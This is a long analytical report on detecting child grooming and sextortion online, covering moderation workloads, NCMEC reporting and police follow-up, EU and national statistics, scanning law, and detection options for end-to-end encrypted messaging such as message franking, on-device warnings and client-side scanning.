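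Only six of the 14 school monitoring companies that O'Daffer and colleagues studied reported having a team of human reviewers. In the example, if each flagged chat took five minutes to read, reviewers would need about 840 hours to check the flags from a million chats, or nearly 11 hours for each grooming chat the detector caught.

If Roblox's software judged each day's messages in 122 million blocks of 50, a 1% false positive rate would produce about 1.2 million false flags a day. Reading them would take nearly 13,000 moderators on eight-hour shifts. Roblox must therefore flag a far smaller share of its traffic, which it can do because it waits for a pattern across many messages. A smaller service with fewer moderators may have to raise its threshold until they can read every flag, and would then miss more groomers because it cannot afford more staff.

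## What happens after a chat is flagged, and does it protect anyone?

If a moderator agrees that a flagged chat shows grooming, the company can close the adult's account and report the chat to NCMEC, which passes it to the police in the country concerned. The police then have to find the person behind the account before they can act. Cases can stall or disappear at every step, and there is less public data on the later steps, so it is hard to tell whether a report protected a child.

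### From a confirmed flag to a report

Closing the account is quick and ends the chat, but the offender can open another account and write to someone else.

American companies must report online enticement to NCMEC once they become aware of it. They have no duty to look for it, so a case that the detector misses or a moderator dismisses never reaches NCMEC unless someone reports it. Reports can also arrive late, as Thorn found for sextortion on Facebook and Instagram.

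NCMEC classes a report as a referral if it contains enough for police to act on, usually user details, images and a possible location. It classes a report as informational if it contains too little information or concerns a viral image that companies have already sent many times. In 2025 NCMEC made 18.8 million referrals and classed 4.5 million reports as informational. These add up to more than the 21.3 million reports it received, probably because some go to several countries. For more than 10% of company reports, NCMEC could not work out where the offence had taken place, so it could not choose a police force to send them to.

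NCMEC also escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025 that were urgent or involved a child in imminent danger, about 145 a day. If this figure is comparable with the 1,400 automatic alerts a day in Coffren's testimony, staff escalated roughly one alert in ten.

### Appeals

Users can appeal when a company removes their content or suspends their account, and the European Commission published the results of these appeals for the EU. Meta's figures count pieces of content, while Google's and Yubo's count accounts.

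| Company | Year | Appeals | Decisions reversed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 2023 | 254,500 | 11,600 | 4.6% |
| Meta | 2024 | 76,900 | 1,800 | 2.3% |
| Google | 2023 | 297 | 10 | 3.4% |
| Google | 2024 | 216 | 19 | 8.8% |
| Yubo | 2023 | 1,159 | about 50 | 4.3% |
| Yubo | 2024 | 31 | 0 | 0% |

Most appeals failed. That may be because the original decisions were nearly always right, but the company that made each decision also handled the appeal. Google kept the San Francisco father's account closed even after police cleared him.

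Meta calculates its error rate by dividing the number of items it restored after appeals by the number it acted on. For 2024 this gives 0.12%, or 1,800 of 1.5 million. Users appealed only about 5% of the decisions, and the method counts all the rest as correct. Some users who didn't appeal will have known that Meta was right, but an innocent person might have been too embarrassed to appeal or might have thought it pointless.

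Yubo's figures are the most relevant to grooming because most of its cases involve solicitation. Its appeals fell by 97% in a year, while its cases fell by only 42%. The Commission could not draw conclusions from such differences because companies did not explain what the appeals covered or why they had reversed decisions.

None of these appeals concerned a report to NCMEC, the step that can lead to a police visit. A user can hardly contest a report without knowing it exists.

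### Why grooming reports rose

NCMEC's grooming reports concerning the EU rose almost fourteenfold in two years, while its reports of all kinds fell:

| Year | Grooming reports | All reports | Grooming share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7,691 | 1,503,431 | 0.5% |
| 2023 | 32,303 | 1,343,857 | 2.4% |
| 2024 | 106,069 | 950,817 | 11.2% |

Part of the rise probably comes from the REPORT Act, a 2024 US law that requires companies to report enticement in the same way as abuse images. Most of the big platforms are American, so the law also affects reports about European users. It cannot explain why grooming reports quadrupled between 2022 and 2023, before it was passed. More grooming, better detectors and more complaints from users could all have contributed, but the counts do not show how much each did.

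A new duty to report can greatly increase the number of reports. The same law covers child sex trafficking, and company reports of trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). Trafficking itself is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years. NCMEC thinks companies used to under-report it and that the new total is more realistic, and the same may be true of grooming. But a legal duty also gives companies a reason to report doubtful cases.

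More reports also mean more work for local police. The Arkansas State Police counted 5,653 reports of enticement in 2025, up 490% in a year, and attributed the increase partly to the REPORT Act, according to KTLO's *Arkansas State Police urge online safety awareness as exploitation reports rise* (2026). Of the 1.4 million enticement reports NCMEC received in 2025, just over 800 involved an offender who had travelled to meet a child.

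EU reports fell overall because those from chat, messaging and email services dropped from about 1,015,000 in 2022 to 344,000 in 2024. NCMEC attributes part of this drop to end-to-end encryption.

### What police do with the reports

NCMEC uses the IP address, the number that identified the internet connection, to decide where to forward a report, according to a ministry reply published by the Austrian Parliament. Police then need the internet provider's records to identify the customer who was using that address. heise online's *Sexual abuse* reports that 75% of leads in Germany result in an identified suspect. Holger Münch, president of the Federal Criminal Police Office (BKA), expected that share to reach 95% if providers had to keep the records for three months.

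Some reports seem to go missing between NCMEC and the police. NCMEC counted 79,174 reports about Poland in 2024, but Poland told the European Commission it had received 9,293. The figures were 75,274 and 9,001 for Italy, and 16,737 and 123 for Greece. The Commission concluded that national statistics are incomplete. That may fully explain the gap, but it doesn't show whether anyone acted on the reports the statistics omit.

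Germany publishes the clearest figures. The BKA received 205,728 reports from NCMEC in 2024 and judged 106,353 of them, or 52%, to be criminally relevant under German law, according to an announcement by the interior ministry, the BKA and the government's commissioner on child sexual abuse (BMI, BKA and UBSKM, 2025). In 2023 it judged 89,336 reports relevant, also about half of the total (Bundestag, 2025). Most of the reports concern images, so this rate does not measure how well software detects grooming in text.

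Donata Vogtschmidt, a Left party member of the Bundestag, called the other half false reports that intrude on the privacy of minors in particular. Her criticism is partly fair, because a company or NCMEC passed each of these files to the police and BKA staff had to look at it. But a report can be irrelevant in Germany even if the software worked as intended, because countries define these offences differently. Sweden also told the Commission that some of the reports it receives do not describe crimes under Swedish law.

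The BKA passed about 16,000 cases to the German states in 2024, compared with 106,353 relevant reports. Several reports can concern the same user, so not all of the difference is lost cases. However, Münch said his staff were already overwhelmed.

Danish police may also have reached a limit. They received 7,556 reports and opened 2,474 cases in 2022, while in 2024 they received 10,918 reports and opened 2,097 cases. The reports may have become weaker, or the police may not have had the capacity to open more cases.

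In Austria, the national unit that handles these reports has had five posts since 2018. Karner (2026), the interior minister, told parliament that it received 15,882 reports in 2023 and 21,830 in 2025. With 4.75 full-time-equivalent staff, the 2025 total is about 4,600 reports per person, or 21 per working day. The unit identifies suspects and victims, then hands each case to the regional police. Austrian law requires police to look into every initial suspicion, so they cannot skip the less promising reports.

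Overloaded police can take years to act on reports. In 2023 Sweden ran a national operation to deal with NCMEC reports that its police had not prioritised, some dating back to 2018. Most of the companies that reported to the Commission keep detected abuse images for at most 12 months, so police who open an old report may find that the company has already deleted the images.

### Children identified and offenders convicted

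Member states told the Commission they had identified 20,071 child victims in 2022, 23,329 in 2023 and 22,473 in 2024. Germany accounts for 19,344 of the 2024 total, but its figure comes from general police statistics on child abuse, which include victims police found without a company's report and cases unrelated to the internet. The other countries together identified 3,129 children in 2024, and several of them also counted online and offline abuse together. Belgium, Portugal and Romania gave no figures.

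Austria counted only children identified from NCMEC reports, finding six in 2022, 13 in 2023 and six in 2024, when it received 18,276 reports. These counts are small relative to the number of reports, but most reports concern images that people share, and the child pictured may live in another country or have been identified years earlier. Police can use such a report to catch the person who shared the image without finding a new victim.

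A few countries gave more detail. Italy identified 500 children in 2024, of whom 130 were victims of sextortion and 135 of grooming. Czechia counted 20 children that year, all victims of sextortion. Sweden included children whom police had identified through chat logs but did not give a separate number for them. None of these figures show whether the first report came from software, a victim or a parent.

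Only Estonia and Sweden confirmed that their conviction figures were limited to cases that began with NCMEC reports. Sweden had 123 such convictions in 2022, 95 in 2023 and 14 in 2024. Estonia had one, 13 and four in the same years. Sweden's 232 convictions compare with about 63,000 reports over the three years, but the two totals are not directly comparable because a trial can end years after the report and one offender may be the subject of many reports. Sweden counts only final judgments, so its low 2024 figure may partly reflect unfinished cases.

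Germany reported 1,779 convictions for 2023 and France 1,223, but neither showed how many resulted from a company's report. The Commission concluded that the available data could not establish a clear link between reports and convictions. The evidence for a link to text detection is weaker still, because even the Swedish and Estonian figures do not separate grooming from images, and a grooming report can begin with a user's complaint rather than a detector.

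The BDK, a union of German detectives, says that a considerable share of investigations into child abuse images begin with reports from providers' detection technology. That is good evidence that scanning for images leads to investigations, but no comparable evidence exists for scanning text.

### What happened when the EU's legal basis lapsed

Companies had no specific EU permission to scan private messages for almost four months in 2026. A temporary exemption from the EU's privacy rules expired on 3 April, and the EU restored it on 23 July with an exception for encrypted services (CP24, *EU renews online child sex abuse detection powers*, 2026). The BKA had warned of a drastic fall in reports.

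No such fall had appeared by late June. According to *Weiterhin massenhaft Hinweise auf Kindesmissbrauch* (Meister, 2026), the BKA was still receiving more than 500 reports a day from NCMEC, compared with an average of about 560 in 2024. The BKA said that the number regularly fluctuates and that it could not yet establish a concrete connection between the slight decline and the lapse.

Meister concludes that the EU does not need the law. Reports did continue without it, but the main reason seems to be that companies went on scanning. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Snap announced that they would continue, relying on other grounds such as the EU's Digital Services Act and their own terms of service. The lapse therefore shows little about what would happen if scanning stopped, and it does not show whether those grounds would survive a court challenge.

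The German numbers have other limits. They cover one country and less than three months, and reports about older messages may have continued to arrive after April. The exemption applied only to private communications, while NCMEC also receives reports about public posts and stored files. Because most reports concern images, grooming reports could have fallen sharply without noticeably changing the total.

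### Was the scanning proportionate?

EU law required the European Commission to assess whether the exemption was proportionate, meaning whether protecting children justified the intrusion into users' privacy. In November 2025 the Commission found the data "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but it saw no indications that the exemption was disproportionate. It also rejected judging the law by the number of children rescued, because abuse does such serious damage to each child.

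The Commission mainly argued that states had identified thousands of children and companies had removed millions of images and videos. It inferred that voluntary reporting had helped identify a significant number of these children.

Breyer calls this an argument from ignorance. He says the Commission treats a lack of evidence against the law as evidence for it, and that legislators should have to prove a measure is necessary before they restrict a fundamental right. He adds that the Commission cannot link 708,894 reports in 2024 to any specific number of convictions, and that companies did not tell it whether they scanned in the least intrusive way, as the law required.

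Breyer is right that if a country cannot tell which of its cases began with a report, its statistics would look much the same whether scanning was very useful or nearly useless. The Commission's claim about thousands of children also rests mostly on Germany's general abuse figures. But the missing data do not support Breyer's conclusion that the reports are mostly "noise" either. NCMEC reports led police to identify children in Austria and led to convictions in Sweden and Estonia, so the reports have had some benefit.

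The data on text are weaker on both sides. No national statistics cover what happened to the people Yubo reported for solicitation. A useful study would follow a sample of one company's flags to the end of the police investigation, recording how long each step took and whether the child was still in contact with the adult. That would require companies, NCMEC and police to share case numbers, which is difficult but needs no new technology.

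### Warning the child, telling a parent or limiting contact

A company can also respond to a flag without reporting anyone, which avoids most of the delays above.

A warning reaches the child immediately, but the child then has to act alone, possibly against someone they trust. Zhang and colleagues asked 51 parents and 23 teenagers to reply to ten simulated approaches, once in a way they thought risky and once in a way they thought safe. The safe replies set boundaries, refused directly, showed awareness of the danger or avoided the request. Both kinds of reply changed as the approaches escalated, which suggests that advice should fit the stage a conversation has reached. The study did not test whether the safe replies work. The teenagers also knew that the survey was about unwanted sexual approaches, whereas a real child may not realise that anything is wrong, which is the main reason to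 have a warning.

Telling a parent brings in an adult who can act the same day, which probably matters most in financial sextortion. But it could harm the child if the abuser is a relative or if the alert reveals that the child is gay. Zhang and colleagues cite research in which teenagers saw random online chats as friendly while parents saw them as a threat, so alerting parents to every such chat would cause many arguments.

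Limiting contact, as Meta does with accounts it suspects of sextortion, does not require the child or parent to act and can work before there is any conversation to analyse. But it does little about someone the child already knows, and a blocked offender can still look for another child.

Only a report can lead to an arrest, and an arrest may protect children the company doesn't know about. A company that only warned and blocked users would therefore leave some dangerous people at large. It can combine the responses, for example by blocking an account as soon as the detector flags it and reporting it only after a moderator has read the chat.

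None of these responses can retrieve a sexual picture that has already left the child's phone. NCMEC's free Take It Down service assigns a hash to an image of someone under 18, and participating platforms can use the hash to find and remove copies. In 2025 it received more than 130,000 requests covering more than 273,000 images and videos. The person in the picture can start the process without automated scanning of anyone's messages, so an on-screen warning could usefully link to the service.

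## Can coercion be detected in end-to-end encrypted messages?

End-to-end encryption stops a service from reading messages, but the service can usually still see which accounts are in contact, and the messages remain readable on both people's phones. Any method of detecting grooming or extortion in encrypted chats has to start from one of these two sources. There are five main methods, which a service can combine.

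| Option | What the software computes | Where | Who learns the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account behaviour | A risk score for an account | The service's servers | The service |
| User reports | Proof that a reported message is genuine | Phones and servers | Moderators, if a user reports |
| On-device warnings | A score for a picture or text | The user's phone | The user |
| Client-side scanning | A match or a score | The user's phone | The service, and possibly the police |
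| Private training and cryptography | A shared detector, or a jointly calculated score | Phones and servers together | Whoever the detector reports to |

### Account behaviour

A service can score accounts on metadata, such as how new they are and how many people refuse their contact requests. If a new account immediately sends requests to 100 accounts that seem to belong to children, and 95 of them refuse, Levy and Robinson consider it reasonable to block the account without reading anything (*Thoughts on Child Safety on Commodity Platforms*, 2022). Both were technical directors in British intelligence and cybersecurity, but the paper is not government policy. They call this example a cartoon, because a careful offender would take time to build an ordinary-looking teenage profile and approach only a few children. They doubt that any software would reliably notice such an account.

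They support this with figures for a Facebook system that uses tens of thousands of features of each account and its connections to look for spammers, scammers, and fake or hijacked accounts. At a threshold where 95% of its flags are correct, it finds half of the abusive accounts. About 5% of Facebook accounts were abusive, so the system must wrongly flag about 0.14% of legitimate accounts. But if only 1 account in 10,000 belonged to a groomer, the same error rates would produce about 28 false flags for each true one.

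Levy and Robinson expect worse results for grooming. A groomer may need to reach only one child, whereas spammers need to reach many people, and the friendship can look normal from outside. People labelling the training data would struggle too, because metadata alone rarely shows whether a friendship is abusive.

Their argument is weaker for financial sextortion. The Nigerian network that Meta removed in 2024 had roughly 125 accounts for each person running it, a ratio much closer to that of spam. Meta's limits on suspected sextortion accounts depend partly on signals such as account age, so they can still work when messages are encrypted.

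Metadata is also poor evidence for the police. Levy and Robinson think a judge would be unlikely to authorise a search because software had given an account a high score that nobody could explain. An innocent person would have no conversation to show that the score was wrong. Metadata therefore seems more useful for limiting what an account can do than for accusing its owner.

One way to limit scanning is to leave only conversations between a child and a new contact without end-to-end encryption. The service could then scan the riskiest chats. But it would have to know which users are children, and children would have less privacy than adults.

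### User reports

Anyone in an encrypted chat can show the messages to a moderator. The difficulty is proving that they are genuine, because the service never saw the text and a user could invent a threat and attribute it to someone else. Facebook dealt with this in its encrypted chats with a technique called message franking:

1. The sender's app computes a short code, called a commitment, from the message and a random key. The code reveals nothing about the message, and in practice nobody can find a different message that fits it.
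2. The app encrypts the message and the key, and sends them to the server along with the commitment.
3. The server can't read the message, but it adds a tag to the commitment that only the server can produce, and passes everything on.
4. The recipient's app decrypts the message and checks that it fits the commitment. If it doesn't, the app rejects the message.
5. To report the message, the recipient sends the server the message, the key, the commitment and the tag. The server checks that the tag is its own and that the message fits.

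The tag prevents users from reporting messages that were never sent, and the check in step 4 prevents senders from making their messages impossible to report. Facebook's first version let senders make abusive attachments unreportable, according to *SoK* (2022), a review of moderation in encrypted services. Cryptographers have since designed versions with stronger guarantees.

Franking verifies one message at a time, so it is poorly suited to cases of grooming and extortion. "I'm sending it to everyone you know" could be blackmail or a remark about a wedding invitation, depending on the surrounding messages. A user could also mislead the moderator by reporting only some of the messages. Timestamps do not fully solve this, because two messages can cross in transit and may then appear in a different order to each person.

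In *Transcript Franking for Encrypted Messaging*, Namavari and Ristenpart (2025) propose a way to verify any part of a conversation. The server counts the messages each person in a chat has sent and received. Whenever someone sends a message or a phone confirms receiving one, the server issues a tagged record with the current counts. Suppose a girl reports two messages from a man, and the records show that they were the fourth and seventh he sent. The moderator can tell that she left out two in between. If the record for the seventh shows that he had received five messages from her, he must have sent it after her fifth arrived. She can also include her own messages, because his phone confirmed receiving them.

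The server needs to store only four numbers for a two-person chat, and it gets no information about the content of unreported messages. Namavari and Ristenpart proved the method secure under standard cryptographic assumptions and explained how messaging services could adopt it.

Franking reduces privacy. Encrypted messaging normally lets people deny having written a message, since the recipient could have forged it. *SoK* (2023), another review, explains that with franking people can no longer deny this to the moderator, though they still can to anyone without the moderator's key. But franking can also protect someone who reports an illegal image. *Outside Looking In* (2022), a guide to moderating encrypted services, points out that it lets them show that they received the image and did not create the message. Not every encrypted service offers franking.

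The larger limit is that somebody has to make a report, and most victims in Thorn's survey had not. Levy and Robinson add that some children do not realise they have been abused until much later, while others are under the offender's control by the time they could report. In their view, relying on reports puts the responsibility on the people harmed most.

### Warnings on the phone

A phone can check messages after decrypting them and show the result only to its owner. Apple and Google already do this for pictures. Apple's Communication Safety feature, which is on by default for under-18s, checks photos and videos on children's devices. It blurs pictures that seem to contain nudity and suggests ways to get help, such as messaging a trusted adult. If a parent has set a passcode, a child under 13 needs it to see the picture. Apple does not learn whether the feature has detected nudity.

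The current version, iOS 27, also covers gore and violence. When the software detects nudity in an iMessage or a FaceTime video call, the child can report the sender. If the child does, the picture goes to Apple for review, and Apple may pass the report to the police. Nothing leaves the phone unless the child decides to send it.

Google Messages has a similar feature. It is on by default for teenagers, who can turn it off unless a parent supervises the account. Google warns that the feature sometimes misses nudity or blurs harmless pictures. Neither company's feature analyses the text of a chat, so neither would detect grooming that involved no pictures.

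On 8 December 2026, WhatsApp launched Scam Alert, an opt-in feature that uses a machine learning model on the user's phone to look for common scam patterns in text (Starks, 2026, *Meta debuts WhatsApp scam alerts, powered by machine learning*). When the model finds them, WhatsApp pauses the chat and shows details such as where the sender is writing from. The user can then block and report the sender, or carry on. The software reports nothing automatically.

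Google's scam detection comes closer to what a grooming detector would have to do. Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes a version of Gemini that runs on the phone and looks for "romance baiting", in which a scammer builds a long relationship with someone before proposing a fraudulent investment. Like grooming, this develops gradually and may look harmless for weeks. *On-Device AI Against Scams* (Geewax and de Andrés, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind and a government technology agency in Singapore are using small Gemma models to catch conversational scams in private chats without sending data to the cloud.

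These products show that software on a phone can classify conversations as well as pictures, but not that it would detect grooming accurately. Google's announcement gives no error rates. A scam also has to end in a request for money or account details, a clear signal that grooming may lack.

A phone's hardware limits which detection model it can run. Google offered the Gemini version of its scam detection for messages only on recent, expensive phones in the United States, Canada and the UK. For phone calls, newer Pixel phones use Gemini and older ones use Google's other on-device models, according to Google's *Use Scam Detection*. The page also warns that the feature is "not 100% accurate". A child with an old phone might therefore get a weaker detector, or none.

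Scam detectors also reduce false alarms by ignoring people the user knows. Google never applies its call detection to the user's contacts, and WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is testing Scam Alert as a limited beta feature* (2026) describes the WhatsApp feature as a check on messages from unknown contacts. A grooming detector that did the same would skip messages from the relatives, coaches and family friends who are often responsible for grooming.

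A feature that runs on the phone may still send some data elsewhere. Google's ordinary spam filter uploads links in messages to check whether they are malicious, and Google may briefly process unencrypted messages on its servers. WhatsApp users who mark a flagged chat as trusted can choose to send it to the company to improve the feature.

A company could use a stronger model by running it on a server, perhaps in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a computer that is meant to keep even the operator from seeing the data. In *Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, Portnoy and Klosowski (2026) worry more about this arrangement than about AI that runs entirely on the device. For scam calls, *One Size Fits All?* (2025) instead has the phone remove private details from a transcript before a model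 in the cloud judges it. That could work for names and bank details, but in grooming the intimate parts of a conversation are often the evidence.

Levy and Robinson describe how a grooming warning could work. A language model on the child's phone would look for signs of grooming, then warn the child, but not the suspected groomer, and suggest reporting the chat. The app would also remember earlier signs of risk. If a sexual conversation led to an exchange of nude pictures and then to threats, the app could block the contact unless the child chose to restore it. They stress that threats can follow within minutes of the first picture.

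This design is attractive because the child decides whether a moderator reads anything, message franking could verify the report, and the software doesn't depend on the offender's phone. But a child who trusts the groomer may dismiss the warning. Levy and Robinson add that people stop paying attention to warnings that aren't fairly reliable. With the detector and base rate from the earlier example, nearly all the warnings would be wrong. A false warning could also damage a real friendship.

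Warnings may be riskier in cases of coercive control, because a partner who checks the victim's phone could see the warning and punish the victim. An app could avoid showing warnings inside the chat, but it can't detect who is holding the phone. Nobody seems to have published a trial of grooming warnings with children, or of similar warnings with people in controlling relationships.

### Client-side scanning

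Client-side scanning can use the same on-device model as a warning, but the phone sends a flagged message or picture to the service without asking the user. This could catch cases that the options above mostly miss, in which the child trusts the groomer or is too frightened to report.

#### Apple's 2021 plan

Apple proposed the best-known system of this kind in August 2021, for images only. An iPhone would have hashed each photo being backed up to iCloud, Apple's online storage, and compared the hash with those of known abuse images. Apple designed cryptographic protections so that it would not learn about other photos, and users could have avoided the scan by turning off the backup.

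Researchers found it fairly easy to create harmless pictures that Apple's software would mistake for abuse images. Many others also criticized the plan. Apple withdrew it and formally abandoned it in December 2022, according to MacRumors' *Apple Expanding iPhone's Communication Safety Feature to More Countries* (2023). The company kept Communication Safety, which warns the child but does not report anything by itself.

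#### The case against

Abelson, Anderson and colleagues (2021) made the best-known case against client-side scanning in *Bugs in our Pockets*, soon after Apple announced its plan. The 14 cryptographers and security researchers include Whitfield Diffie and Ronald Rivest, two of the inventors of modern public-key encryption. They argue that client-side scanning is automated bulk interception spread across everyone's devices. Encryption still protects the message in transit, but that matters little if software has already searched it for the authorities. They conclude that the law should treat such scanning like wiretapping, and that countries that ban bulk interception should ban it too.

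"Bugs in Our Pockets: The Risks of Client-Side Scanning" argues that scanning on the phone is in some ways worse than older proposals to weaken encryption, because the software can search stored photos and notes as well as messages. It also creates new points of attack, since most phones have security flaws and hostile governments, criminals and abusive partners could use software that searches a phone and sends the results elsewhere. The paper also warns that governments would press to extend the scanning to other content.

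#### The case for

Levy and Robinson reply that encryption disables the most effective tools for protecting children, and that nobody has proved on-device scanning cannot be made safe. In 2021 British police received 102,842 reports from NCMEC and passed 20,038 of them to local forces. That year more than 6,500 people were arrested or attended voluntary interviews over child abuse offences, and police safeguarded more than 8,700 children. Levy and Robinson acknowledge that they cannot show how many of these outcomes resulted from the reports.

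In an ECPAT survey of 9,410 adults in eight European countries, over 75% thought that detecting child abuse was at least as important as personal privacy. This shows broad support for the aim, but people might answer differently if they were asked about software on their own phones and told how often it was wrong.

Child protection bodies also defend detection, though not always the same kind. According to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning*, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that keeps a list of known abuse images, considers matching such images effective and privacy-preserving. That argument does not carry over to text. A coalition of children's rights groups wants companies to have permanent legal permission to look for every form of child sexual abuse, including grooming. Its argument concerns voluntary detection in general, and EU legislators have so far kept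 encrypted services out of their rules.

#### Where the two sides answer each other

Levy and Robinson argue that a company moderator and NCMEC would both check a match before it reached the police. These checks would make a wrongful arrest less likely, but Abelson and colleagues object to the search itself, which happens whether or not anyone is arrested.

Levy and Robinson also compare scanning with antivirus and fraud detection software, which sometimes incriminates the device's owner. Abelson and colleagues answer that client-side scanning, unlike antivirus software, works against the user. Both are partly right, because scanning a child's phone for groomers is meant to protect its owner, but scanning all adults' phones protects other people, and nearly all of those adults have done nothing wrong.

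Levy and Robinson point out that the messaging company would write and update the scanning code like the rest of its app, and that operating systems already have far more access to the phone. That is a good answer to the fear that every device would carry a separate government program. However, they accept that the extra code would process pictures from strangers and could contain remotely exploitable flaws.

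Determined offenders can avoid checks of this kind. Levy and Robinson think this matters less for grooming than when offenders exchange abuse images with each other, because the check also runs on the child's phone, and a child has little reason to tamper with it.

Critics also worry that somebody could secretly add other pictures to the list of abuse images. Levy and Robinson propose that child protection charities agree on one list and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of it, so that any change would be visible. Phones would not use a list that did not match the fingerprint, and outside auditors would check that the list contained only abuse images. This seems a reasonable answer for known images, if governments change the laws that now prevent such audits and people trust the charities.

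#### Why text is harder

None of this protection applies to text, because there is no list of grooming conversations to match against. A published fingerprint could prove that every phone runs the same language model, but an auditor could not tell from inspecting the model which conversations it would flag. The auditor would have to test it on many sample chats and would still miss some of its behaviour.

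The model would also have to fit on the phone, so it would be smaller than one on a company's servers. Levy and Robinson assume an attacker could copy an image model from an app with no effort, and they think the same would be true of language models. They do not see this as a serious problem, because the aim is to warn the child. But a model trained on real victims' chats might reveal parts of those chats to anyone who copied it.

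Microsoft's image-matching tool, PhotoDNA, is estimated to make one false match in 50 billion, although that figure comes from private tests that assumed nobody was trying to fool it. The grooming detector in the earlier example has a false positive rate 500 million times higher. A moderator can settle a disputed image match by comparing two pictures, but deciding whether a conversation is grooming takes judgement, and careful people may disagree.

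If that detector reported chats automatically, a service that now reads none of its users' encrypted chats would receive about 128 harmless chats for every one that involved grooming. These false alarms are a stronger objection to scanning text than to scanning for known images, and better security would not remove that objection.

Levy and Robinson propose letting the child decide whether to share most flagged conversations. The software would report automatically only when it is highly confident, for instance when a groomer sends a known abuse image or is making immediate plans to meet the child. Software can identify a known image by matching, but to identify plans to meet, it would have to distinguish a groomer's messages from those of two teenagers arranging a date, and be right nearly every time.

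Abelson and colleagues object to software that reveals what it finds to the authorities. A warning that stays on the phone is closer to the antivirus software they accept. For text, then, the positions in the two papers are closer than their reputations suggest. They differ mainly on whether a flag should ever leave the phone without the user's agreement.

### Private training and cryptography

Methods in the last group protect the data used to build a detector, or hide a message while software scores it. They don't detect anything by themselves, so a company would combine them with one of the other options.

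The random noise that Chehbouni and colleagues added to their federated grooming detector is meant to provide a mathematical guarantee called differential privacy. A training method M is differentially private if, for any two data sets x and x′ that differ in one item, and any set S of possible results:

Pr[M(x) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) in S] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small allowance for failure. The team used ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001 in two of its versions. Apart from that allowance, any result is then at most about 2.7 times as likely with a given item in the data as without it, so someone who sees the model learns little about whether the item was there. The item can be one piece of a chat or everything one person has written, and protection is much stronger when it covers everything the person has written.

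The results depended on where the team added the noise:

| Where the noise enters | What it protects | Recall | False positive rate | Latency-weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | | 85% | 3% | 0.64 |
| The representation of the text on each phone | Single pieces of chat | 64% | 2% | 0.52 |
| The training on each phone | Single pieces of chat | 86% | 4% | 0.61 |
| The combined updates on the server | Each user's whole history | 86% | 3% | 0.63 |

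Adding noise to the text itself lowered the score the most. Making the privacy setting twice as strict reduced the score to 0.06, which is useless. The milder setting offered less privacy than it might seem, because the altered text stays close in meaning to the original and a sexual message may still be recognisable as one.

Adding noise during training on the phone reduced accuracy slightly, but it hides only whether a particular piece of chat was in the data. A child may contribute thousands of pieces, and the team thought the whole history should be protected. The last version does that with almost no loss of accuracy, but users have to trust the server, and the method needs many participants, which is a problem when labelled grooming chats are scarce.

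These results come from simulated phones and decoy chats, so the drawbacks could be greater in real use. Most real phones would hold only harmless chats, which could not be used to train the model to recognize grooming. The team therefore gave each simulated phone the same small set of harmless and grooming examples. New examples would have to come from users who report grooming, but victims often trust the person grooming them. A parent or social worker could check flagged chats instead, but that would expose the victim's conversations to another person.

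A phone and a server can also use secure multiparty computation, a cryptographic method, to calculate a score together without the server seeing the message or the phone receiving the model. In 2022 Levy and Robinson considered this too slow for immediate use with machine learning classifiers.

One proposed system for detecting known images would have several servers check each picture jointly. The charities would learn which listed image had been sent, but not who sent it. The messaging service would not learn which image it was, but it would still learn that a particular account had sent a listed one.

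Differential privacy limits what a model reveals about the chats it was trained on, but it does not protect the chats the model later scans. A detector trained under a very strict privacy guarantee could still flag a particular 15-year-old's chat to a company as sexual, and a moderator could then read it.

Chehbouni and colleagues warn companies against promising users otherwise. They add that even the training guarantee is narrower than most people would expect. It protects each person's own data, but other people also write about that person, so a teenager's secret may be in a friend's messages.

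## What does the law allow or require?

As of early December 2026, companies in the EU are allowed to scan unencrypted private messages for grooming, but no law requires them to. American companies can also choose whether to scan, but they must report what they find. Britain's regulator has a power it could use to make a service scan private messages, and Australia requires some services to look for known abuse material. European human rights law limits how much further the EU and Britain could go.

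### Why the EU needs an exception

The ePrivacy Directive, a 2002 law on the confidentiality of communications, bars companies from intercepting messages, or analysing the data about them, without the users' consent. Scanning for grooming would not work if it depended on consent, since a groomer could refuse. Messaging apps and webmail came under the directive only on 21 December 2020, when a new definition in EU telecoms law took effect. Until then, companies that scanned chats had to comply only with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which allows the use of personal data on several grounds besides consent.

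Member states could have written their own exceptions to the ePrivacy Directive, but not all did. In July 2021 the EU therefore adopted a temporary exception, Regulation 2021/1232, and later extended it to 3 April 2026. The regulation suspends two articles of the directive for companies that meet its conditions. It does not itself give them a right to scan, so each company still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

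The exception lapsed because the legislators disagreed about its scope. The Council, which represents the member states' governments, backed the Commission's proposal to extend it unchanged for two years. On 11 March, Parliament voted 458 to 103 for an extension with limits, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament approves Commission's proposal to extend ePrivacy Directive derogation* reported. Negotiations between the institutions failed five days later. A Council spokesperson blamed members of Parliament who "insisted on amending the scope", according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on extending ePrivacy Directive derogation fail* (2026).

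More than 245 organisations condemned the failure in the *Joint Statement on the End of EU Legal Basis to Detect CSA* (2026), published by the child rights coalition ECLAG. The statement warned that services would no longer be able to detect abuse material, but several large companies kept scanning and reports to German police barely fell. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) called this scanning illegal. The companies cited other legal grounds, but the preamble to the law that replaced the exception supports Meister. It states that providers cannot rely on the GDPR to keep scanning without an exception or a national law. No court seems to have decided the question.

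The replacement, Regulation (EU) 2026/1881, passed in July and applies until 3 April 2028. *EU-Rat will für mehr Überwachung offenbar tricksen* (Rudl, 2026) attributes its passage to a political manoeuvre by Parliament's president, Roberta Metsola.

### Does the exception cover grooming and extortion?

The exception expressly covers grooming. The new law, *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), defines online child sexual abuse as abuse material and "solicitation of children".

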